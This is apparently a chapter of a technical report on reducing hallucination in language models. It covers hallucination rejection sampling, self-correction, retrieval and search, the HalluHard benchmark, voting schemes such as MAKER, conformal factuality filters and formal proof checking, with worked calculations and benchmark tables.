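### Checkpoints in long answers

Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, present SHARS, a method that treats each accepted segment of a long answer as a checkpoint. SHARS can use any hallucination detector, but they tested it with a modified form of semantic entropy.

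According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, after each sentence the program measures the semantic entropy of each claim and treats any claim above a threshold as a hallucination. It keeps sentences whose claims all pass, rewrites mixed ones to include only the accepted claims, and rejects sentences in which every claim fails. After a set number of rejections in a row, it ends the answer. A model can therefore write two paragraphs about a person's career and then stop when its claims about a particular period keep failing.

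Rewriting preserves a lot of useful material. Without it, the program had to discard every sentence with a doubtful claim, and the share of prompts it answered fell from 92% to 54%.

SHARS keeps a rejected sentence in the context while the model writes the next one, so that the model moves on to another fact. If the program deleted the sentence at once, the model might well produce it again. SHARS leaves the rejected sentence out when testing whether the new claims are reliable. This method produced more supported facts than sampling again from the checkpoint.

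Three of these methods have results on FActScore, a test in which a program splits generated biographies into single facts and checks each against a reference source:

| Method and model | Facts supported before | Facts supported after | Prompts answered | Cost compared with ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, Llama-3-8B | 35.9% | 37.7% | no abstention step | 5% to 20% more time |
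| HalluCana, Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 36.0% | 56% | about 6 times the tokens per fact |
| SHARS, strictest setting, Qwen3-32B | 52.4% | 78.4% | 82% | roughly 10 to 50 times the computation |

The models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. SHARS did more than shorten the answers, because the average number of supported facts rose from 9.7 to 11.1 while unsupported ones fell from 8.8 to 3.1. HalluCana's answers were nearly as long as before, but it declined almost half of the requests.

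### Models that correct themselves

A model can also correct its own answers. The simplest way is to ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer, a method called Self-Refine. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this raised FActScore results by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points but took more than five times as long as ordinary generation. Chang and colleagues found that it could make answers worse. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia fell from 64.8% to 54.6%, and Gemma-2-2B's in mathematics fell from 60.9% to 50.2%.

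Self-correction can easily make a model less accurate if it is usually right. If 65 of 100 answers are right and the model wrongly changes a fifth of those, it loses 13 right answers. It then has to correct 13 of the 35 wrong answers, or 37%, to return to its original accuracy.

Developers can train models to correct themselves more reliably by taking an answer that contains a mistake, inserting a correction right after the mistake and training the model on the result. They should exclude the mistaken words from the training loss, or the model will also learn to make the mistake. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar habit in reasoning models without such examples. If a developer scores only the final answer, reasoning that contains a mistake and then corrects it still earns the full reward.

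A correction in the middle of an answer doesn't remove the original claim, so the reader sees both. A reasoning model can avoid this by correcting itself in the working it writes before the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models to explore freely in this working but put only well-supported claims in the answer, a method they call Calibration-Aware Generation.

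For the training examples, each model first wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A program split the reasoning into single claims, looked for evidence with a search engine and labelled each step "reliable" or "unreliable" according to the share of its claims that had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. From these examples, the model learned to produce the reasoning, the labels and the more cautious answer in one pass, without a search engine or a second model.

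Luo and colleagues measured a combined score for accuracy and helpfulness on five sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 71.8, while a version that abstained from whole questions scored 24.2 because it left out so much. The labels affect what the model writes, since changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the answers longer and the opposite change made them shorter.

With Calibration-Aware Generation, three Qwen3 models also finished 21% to 37% sooner, mainly because their final answers were 56% to 63% shorter. The shorter answers could be a drawback for someone who wanted detail, and the combined score may not reflect this because supported claims beyond a set number don't raise it.

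### How missed errors set the floor

A short calculation shows how far this kind of loop can go. Let f be the share of a model's claims that are false, m the share of false claims that the detector misses, and a the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The program resamples each flagged claim until the detector accepts one. If every new attempt is independent, the share of accepted claims that are false is:

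f · m / (f · m + (1 − f) · (1 − a))

Suppose that 10% of claims are false and that the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 100 first attempts, it accepts 2 false claims and 81 true ones. So 2/83 of the accepted claims, or 2.4%, are false. An answer with 30 claims is wholly correct 48% of the time, compared with 4% without the detector, assuming that errors are independent. (Snowballing makes errors cluster, so at the same average rate more answers would be wholly correct.)

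Other catch rates, with the same 10% of false alarms, give:

| False claims caught | False claims left in the answer | 30-claim answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| none (no detector) | 10% | 4% |
| 72% | 3.3% | 36% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 48% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 99.2% | 0.1% | 97% |

The 72% row assumes that the best probe Obeso and colleagues tested on long factual answers, which had an AUROC of 0.90, would do equally well here. Catching 99.2% of false claims with the same rate of false alarms would take an AUROC of about 0.995, if the scores of true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width.

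More resampling doesn't help, because the program never resamples an error that the detector has missed. In the 80% example, the program needs only 1.2 attempts per claim on average. False alarms hardly affect accuracy. A detector that never flagged a true claim but still missed a fifth of the false ones would leave 2.2% of claims false instead of 2.4%.

A stricter threshold would catch more errors with the same detector, but it would also flag many more true claims. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector in the 80% example would have to flag more than three-quarters of the true claims to bring false ones down to 0.1%. The program would then need about five attempts per claim, and it would tend to accept safe, familiar facts instead of the ones the user wanted.

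### Why resampling fails on a repeated belief

The calculation assumes that each new attempt has a 90% chance of being true. That is reasonable if the model spreads its probability across several dates. But if it has firmly stored the wrong date, it will give that date on every attempt.

If the detector gives the claim the same bad score every time, the program will reject the claim forever unless it limits the number of attempts. If the score varies and the claim has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten. If half of the errors in the example were of this kind, resampling until the detector accepts a claim would leave about 6% of claims false, compared with 2.4% if all errors were independent.

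The program should therefore stop resampling after a few failures and delete the claim, abstain or search. If it deleted every flagged claim without resampling, 2.4% of the remaining claims would still be false, but a 30-claim answer would shrink to about 25 claims, and nearly 3 of the deleted claims would be true.

Snowballing makes such errors harder to catch. *Reliability Scales Inversely* compared the first in a run of false claims with those that directly followed. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, meaning the model's answers about them varied less. There were also almost four times as many later claims as first ones. A program that relies on semantic entropy is therefore most likely to catch the error at the start of a run.

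Detectors for long answers are still fairly weak. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that signals such as token probability and entropy could not reliably do better than chance at separating correct from incorrect claims in long answers. Trained probes do better, but the detector in SHARS had an AUROC of only 0.73 on biographies.

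### How close published results come to zero

No published result for these methods comes close to zero hallucination. Even at its strictest setting, SHARS left more than a fifth of the facts in its biographies unsupported. The best figure Papernotes gives is 80.6% supported, for SHARS applied to a model already trained specifically for factual accuracy. Some of the unsupported facts may be true but missing from the reference source, so the real error rate is probably somewhat lower.

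SHARS reduced the ratio of unsupported to supported facts from 0.91 to 0.28, multiplying it by 0.31. The detector in the 80% example would multiply the ratio by 0.22. Getting from SHARS's starting point to one false claim in a thousand would mean multiplying it by about 0.001, and adjusting the threshold can't close a gap that large.

Calibration-Aware Generation inherits errors from its training examples. In a sample of 1,000, GPT-5's rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. About one-fifth of the claims in the answers the model learned to imitate were therefore unsupported.

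The results of LettucePrevent (2026) depended heavily on the detector. It reduced numeric errors by more than 60% with a number checker, but did much worse with a learned detector. A fixed rule can be very reliable when a program can decide exactly whether a number is acceptable, but it can't check whether the sentence around the number describes the right person or event.

These results may understate what the approach can do today. The models that wrote the answers had at most 32 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. A stronger model would start with fewer false claims and might give a clearer internal signal. Outside researchers can't test most of these methods on the leading commercial models, because the methods need activations or full token probabilities that the developers don't normally share. The developers could run the tests themselves, and the most useful figure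 they could publish is the share of false claims the detector misses.

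## Search and supplied documents

A model can look up a fact it never stored, but it can't produce that fact reliably by trying again. Yona and colleagues give the example of asking which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on, a question that is hard for closed-book models. Few web pages are likely to mention this, so a model may well not have learned it, but a search engine needs to find only one good page.

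### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant text and gives it to the model before the model answers:

1. The program turns the user's question into a query, such as "To Serve and Protect Canadian series US debut station".
2. A search engine, or an index of a company's own documents, returns a list of candidates.
3. The program cuts the candidates into passages, ranks them by relevance and keeps the best few.
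4. It places those passages in front of the question, with an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes an answer and cites a passage for each claim.

For the ranking, many systems use a second network that converts any text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q is the list for the query and d the list for a passage, the usual measure of relevance is:

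similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

This measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It lets the program match "debuted" with "first aired", even though they share no words. But a passage about the show's Canadian debut would score almost as high as one about its American debut, because the measure reflects the topic and not whether the passage answers the question.

In agentic search, the model controls these steps itself. It writes a query, reads the results, opens a page, and either searches again or answers. If the first query finds nothing about the American broadcast, the model can look for the production company and search that company's history.

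Search removes the main cause of errors about rare facts, which is that the model hasn't stored them. Given the right page, the model needs only the general skill of using text it has just read, and that skill works even on names it has never seen. The fact also doesn't need to be stored in the parameters, whose limited capacity is the basis of one argument that hallucination is unavoidable.

Web search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small reasoning models got less than a quarter of the answers right without outside sources. GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% with web search, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so scores can't improve much further.

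### Six ways to fail

A model with search can still give a false answer or a bad citation for any of these reasons:

- The search finds nothing relevant and the model answers anyway.
- The page is wrong or out of date.
- The model misreads the page.
- The model cites a page that doesn't support its sentence.
- The model trusts its memory over a page that is right.
- The model never searches.

A hypothetical example shows how these failures combine. Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it can't answer from memory. It searches on 95 of them and finds a relevant page for 90% of those, or about 86. If the page is right 98% of the time and the model reports it correctly 97% of the time, it gives about 81 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The model can avoid errors on the 9 or 10 questions where the search found nothing by abstaining whenever a search fails. Errors are harder to prevent on the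 4 it got wrong and the 5 it never searched, because there is no failed search to trigger abstention.

Models have become fairly good at reporting that a document lacks the answer. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests whether they invent evidence, using 204 questions about figures missing from the supplied documents. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, inventing evidence nearly one time in five. Even a perfect score on 204 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

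Errors in the web pages themselves are harder to guard against. If every website has copied the same wrong birthday, search will return the false date that the model learned in training, and the model will cite a page for it. Search helps when at least one accessible page has the correct date and the model has some reason to prefer that page.

Yona and colleagues discuss conflicts between a page and the model's memory, but they don't report how often models resolve them wrongly. A model can err by ignoring a page that corrects it, or by abandoning a correct belief because a poor page contradicts it.

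### Faithfulness to a supplied article

Summarising is a good way to test whether a model misreads or embellishes a text, because the model doesn't have to search or remember facts. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs such a test on more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000 in the original version. The model should summarise each article, or decline with a set sentence if the text is unreadable or too thin. A detection program then checks whether each summary is consistent with its article.

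Secondary reports put Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate on this test at 12.1%. This isn't directly comparable to the model's 2.2% rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions, because a summary contains many statements and one unsupported detail can be enough to fail it. If each summary made ten statements and errors were independent, a 12.1% failure rate would mean that about 1.3% of the statements were unsupported. Some of those could still be true, such as a person's first name that the model knew and the article left out.

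Even so, Argon's results suggest that abstaining and staying faithful are different skills. Abstaining well requires a model to detect that its memory of a fact is weak, while summarising faithfully requires it to leave out details that aren't in the article, even ones it remembers well. Training a model to say "I don't know" presumably does little for summarising, since the article always gives it something to say. However, this is only one model, and comparing both scores across many models would provide stronger evidence.

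### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark because tests such as SimpleQA had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

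For law, research and medicine, the checking works like this:

1. A language model extracts single claims, each with its citation, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
2. The judging program searches the web for the cited source and other evidence. It can search up to five times, and it opens full web pages and PDFs where a search engine's short extract might not be enough.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
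4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

Under this definition, a true sentence with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. A claim that accurately repeats a mistaken source should pass, so HalluHard can't measure how often the sources themselves are wrong.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer instead. It marks the answer as a hallucination if any installation command, import or function call refers to something that doesn't exist. (A formal checker could catch many of these errors.)

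Two human annotators independently checked more than 120 claims about research papers, which took around ten hours. They agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about whether the source supported the claim. The automatic judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The hallucination rates, in percent, were:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
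|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but Opus did slightly worse with it in programming, as did GPT-5.2-thinking in law. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so search probably had little effect in those two cases. In law, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off and 25.7% at high effort, although medium effort did worse than low. More effort made almost no difference to Opus.

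Both models have since had several successors. Secondary reports put GPT-6 Astra's rate with search at 27.2%, which would be only a modest improvement on Opus 4.5.

These rates are very different from the 0.7% to 1.0% that OpenAI published for GPT-5-thinking with browsing on three tests of long factual answers. Those tests mostly cover subjects that are well documented on the web. HalluHard's questions cover obscure papers and detailed guidelines, and each claim in an answer must be true and have a supporting source. Neither set of figures is the rate an ordinary user would experience.

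### Real sources that don't support the sentence

Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed on the research questions. Subtracting the claims with a bad reference from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
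| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search nearly eliminates invented references. But it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cite a real paper that doesn't support them. This second error is also harder to notice, because a reader can confirm in a minute that a paper exists but may have to read all of it to check what it found.

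In one example from the paper, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the citation details were correct, but the benchmark's questions were chosen to have answers that should not change over time.

The main obstacle seems to be access to the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models in this test couldn't open directly from the links their searches returned. A model that has seen only a title and an abstract can easily invent plausible methods and results. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains much of the gap between the two models, because Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers. If so, Opus's better score partly reflects sources that were easier to read, and better tools could remove a good share of these errors without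 any change to the model.

In fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose as users asked follow-up questions, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again. This resembles the way errors snowball within a single answer. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, probably because users' requests tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

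### Legal research tools

Lawyers were early customers for retrieval systems, and the best-known early hallucination rates come from legal research tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial tools that draw on legal databases and found rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are better treated as historical, because developers have since replaced the models behind the tools several times, although *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026) presents them as current.

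HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, partly updates that study. It reuses 200 of the study's legal questions and adds 50 based on California bar exams. With search, the hallucination rates were 33.0% for Opus 4.5 and 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These rates don't show whether commercial legal tools have improved, because the early study counted whole answers, while HalluHard counts single claims and tests general-purpose models that search the open web rather than products connected to a legal database. A fair comparison would put the original questions to the current commercial tools and score the answers in the original way.

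Search may have helped GPT-5.2-thinking so little in law because of the type of question. One question is whether a witness may testify that the defendant had spoken of plans to visit his mother on the day of the alleged crime. Evidence textbooks cover the relevant rule, so the model probably knows it already. It is harder to apply the rule and to find a source that supports the exact sentence the model writes.

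### Does closed-book hallucination still matter?

Some developers and users see closed-book tests as increasingly irrelevant. AA-Omniscience turns off search, which the leading chatbots have, so it measures a product that few people use. A model that can look up which station a series debuted on doesn't need to remember it, so a developer might do better to improve search than to train the model on more trivia. The 95.1% on SimpleQA is good evidence for this view.

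Yona and colleagues disagree, arguing that search solves the problem of storing facts but creates a problem of control, because the system has to determine when to search and what information to rely on. A low error rate may then show only that the search engine is good, and the weakness will reappear when the search fails or returns something unexpected.

One practical objection is cost. Fan and colleagues' judge needed only about 11 cents' worth of search queries to check ten answers containing about 120 claims, but most of the expense came from running the language model. At up to 1,500 words of evidence per claim, the model could have to read 180,000 words to check those ten answers. That expense is trivial for a court filing, but a chatbot that did this for every sentence would be slow and expensive. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents searched far more than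 they needed to.

A developer could save money by having the model search only when its confidence is low, but its confident errors would then go unchecked. The AA-Omniscience results give a rough idea of how common those errors would be. If each model searched on exactly the questions that it now leaves unanswered or half-answered, Argon would search on about half the questions and answer 2.2% wrongly without searching. Claude Fable 5.1 would search on fewer than 10% and answer about 22% wrongly without searching. Real products don't follow this rule, and a developer can instruct a model to search more readily. Still, a closed-book test is useful even for a model with search, because it can measure how often the model would be wrong but too confident to search.

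The questions models guess on tend to be ones where search would help. Fan and colleagues asked models identically worded questions about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones, probably because the training text mentions an obscure painting enough to make its name seem familiar but not enough to answer the question. A model that searched only when a name was unfamiliar would therefore look up invented paintings but still guess about some real ones.

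The model's confidence in its memory also matters after it has found a page. Suppose the page and the model's memory disagree, and exactly one of them is right. If pages of this kind are right 95% of the time, the model's memory of such facts is right 60% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently, then the page is right in about 93% of these conflicts. If the model's memory is right 99% of the time instead, the page is right in only about 16% of them. A model that can't tell reliable memories from unreliable ones has to use the same rule for choosing between page and memory in both cases.

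The case for ignoring closed-book tests is stronger for accuracy than for discrimination, because search can supply most missing facts but makes a model's sense of what it knows more useful. Yona and colleagues want tests of search agents to penalise a model for searching for facts it already knows, and for trusting a source that contradicts those facts, even when the final answer is right. To score either behaviour, a tester would first need a closed-book test to find out what the model knows.

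## How close outside checks can come to zero error

Search gives a model better evidence, but the model still has to use it correctly. Other systems leave the final decision to something outside the model, such as a vote, a statistical threshold or a checking program. Some of these systems have made no errors in a test, and some have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on conditions that ordinary questions often don't meet.

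### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

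MAKER asks a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each call includes the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The program repeats the call until one reply has appeared k more times than any other, then uses the position from that reply in the call for the next move. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in them. With k set to 3, MAKER made every move correctly.

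The chance of a wrong decision is easy to work out if votes are independent and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Let p be the probability that a vote is right. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes, and that exact sequence has probability p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability (1 − p)^(w+k) · p^w. The original is more probable by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image, the right answer is more likely to win overall by that same factor, so:

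P(step fails) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For p = 0.99, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 99, and the failure rate drops about a hundredfold with each increase in k:

| Lead required, k | Chance that a step fails | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect 20-disk run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

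One extra vote per step turns a run that would probably fail into one that would almost certainly succeed. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, the model's error rate on short replies was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks remain practical.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle perfectly. They supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure. In a preliminary test of another version, the model had to split up the problem on its own. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

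MAKER's main limitation as evidence about hallucination is that every call contained all the information the model needed, so the model had to avoid slips but never had to recall a fact.

### When votes share an error

In the formula, p is the model's chance of being right on one particular question, and an average over many questions can hide large differences in p. Suppose a model is always right about 99 facts and always wrong about one. Its average accuracy is 99%, but voting won't change any of its answers. If the model gives the same false answer to a question 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, voting makes the error more likely. The false answer wins 93% of the time when the required lead is three votes and 97% when it is four. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as more votes are taken from a single model, accuracy approaches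 the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

Even MAKER had one step, number 10,241, that took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model misread the list of disks on a peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these replies proposed the same illegal move but described different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate answers, which can only have helped the right one. The first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these cases.

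Factual errors are more likely to repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models the same questions and drew 15 further answers whenever the first was wrong. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but the number that appeared in all 16 answers stayed about the same or rose slightly, and voting can't correct those.

Having different models vote on an answer helps less when they make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always made the same one. Results from larger groups are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice test to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best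 single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve.

A standard formula converts N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent.

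Choosing more varied models reduces wrong answers somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), varied groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable but less varied groups on all ten benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they gave only about 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, perhaps because all the models were trained on the same myths. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, but they gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

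A vote also can't produce an answer that none of the voters gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since a faulty answer key would also cause every model to be marked wrong.

### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

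Some methods delete doubtful claims and guarantee how often the remaining text will be free of error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted an established statistical technique, conformal prediction, for this purpose. Their filter works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into single claims.
2. GPT-4 answers the question five more times, and each claim gets a score based on how many of those answers support it.
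3. The program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the others into a new answer.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in answers to n held-out questions as true or false. For each question, the program finds the lowest threshold that, like every higher one, leaves only true claims. It then sorts these n thresholds from low to high and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept. With 99 questions and an α of 0.1, it picks the 90th.

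The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, though its value is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the 99 others, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or the scores are poor, but with poor scores the filter has to delete more true claims to reach the same target.

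"Correct with probability 1 − α" therefore means that, with α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered answers on average contain no false claim. A particular answer can have a lower chance of being right. If nine-tenths of the questions are about history and one-tenth are about drug doses, the filter could meet its target even if every answer about drug doses contained an error.

The share of claims the filter removes depends on the task. On biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing around half of all claims. On questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by removing roughly a tenth of the steps. The filter cut a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his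 dates, nationality, region and occupation. It removed everything from the answer about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer normally has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the threshold using 25 questions at a time, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets. A filter meant to make 80% of answers error-free could easily achieve 71% or 89%.

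Pushing α towards zero soon becomes impractical. A useful guarantee needs α to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled questions, so limiting faulty answers to one in a thousand requires at least 999 labelled questions, and one in a million requires 999,999. With the minimum number, the program has to use the strictest threshold that any of those questions needed. If one answer contained a false claim that all five other answers supported, that threshold would delete almost every claim. Repeated errors therefore limit this method as well, although here they reduce coverage instead of accuracy.

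### When the questions or the model change

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter on models that also received reference material, such as a person's Wikipedia page. At high factuality targets, the filter emptied many answers or left too little to answer the question. The usual measure doesn't reflect this because it counts an empty answer as correct.

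The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the answers. A threshold set on GPT-4's claims could miss its target when the researchers applied it to claims from other models, especially in mathematics. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target but left far more answers empty.

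*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that, even with the same questions and the same model, changing the temperature or storing the parameters less precisely to save memory can break the assumptions behind the guarantee. Developers routinely make such changes, and users would have no way to notice that the guarantee no longer applied.

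Recalibrating on current data can restore the guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) did this for a filter that sends doubtful citations to a human reviewer. The guarantee held again, but the reviewer had more citations to check. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers whose combined scores pass a calibrated threshold, rather than deleting claims afterwards. At the same target, this gave more useful answers than filtering, especially when claims depended on one another.

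### Proofs and programs

A proof assistant such as Lean can guarantee more than a statistical filter. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Unless the kernel has a bug or an axiom is false, a proof that passes is correct. A model can therefore try thousands of proofs, and its mistakes only waste computing time. In the earlier formula for resampling, the kernel corresponds to a detector that misses no false claims, so no errors remain however often the model is wrong. Mathematicians can therefore rely on proofs found by AI systems if they pass this check.

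Running code gives a weaker guarantee. If a program calls a function that the model made up, it will normally crash when it reaches that line, which exposes the error. But tests show only that the program works on the inputs somebody tried. Similarly, if a model uses code to add up a company's costs, the arithmetic will be right, but the total will still be wrong if the model copied one of the costs incorrectly.

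Combining models is much more useful when a reliable test can check their answers. On programming tasks graded by running the code, Chen found that all the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks. A system with access to the same tests could try each model's program until one passed, solving the other 92.1% and abstaining when none did. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but there was no such test to pick out the right answer.

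### What a formal checker doesn't check

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives several examples of Lean files that compile without expressing the intended theorem. In one, the definition of a congruent number (a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides) was a placeholder, "True". If every number met that definition, Lean would accept a one-line proof that 1 is a congruent number, which Fermat showed to be false.

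Other mistranslations make a true theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The formal version must say that the set isn't empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. If the translation omits this condition, no valid proof exists, so the user gets no answer but isn't misled. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of an automatic translator's statements differed in meaning from the originals.

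Mistranslation is a particular problem when the original contains an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the formal version wouldn't compile until the system corrected the mistake. Lean would then check the corrected step instead of the one the student wrote. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction.

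The same problem affects ordinary software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The engineers had to revise the specification extensively before it described the behaviour they wanted.

### The Licensing Oracle

For everyday facts, the nearest equivalent to a proof assistant is a gate, a program that checks every claim against a database. *Incentives or Ontology?* proposes this remedy, using a design from *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025).

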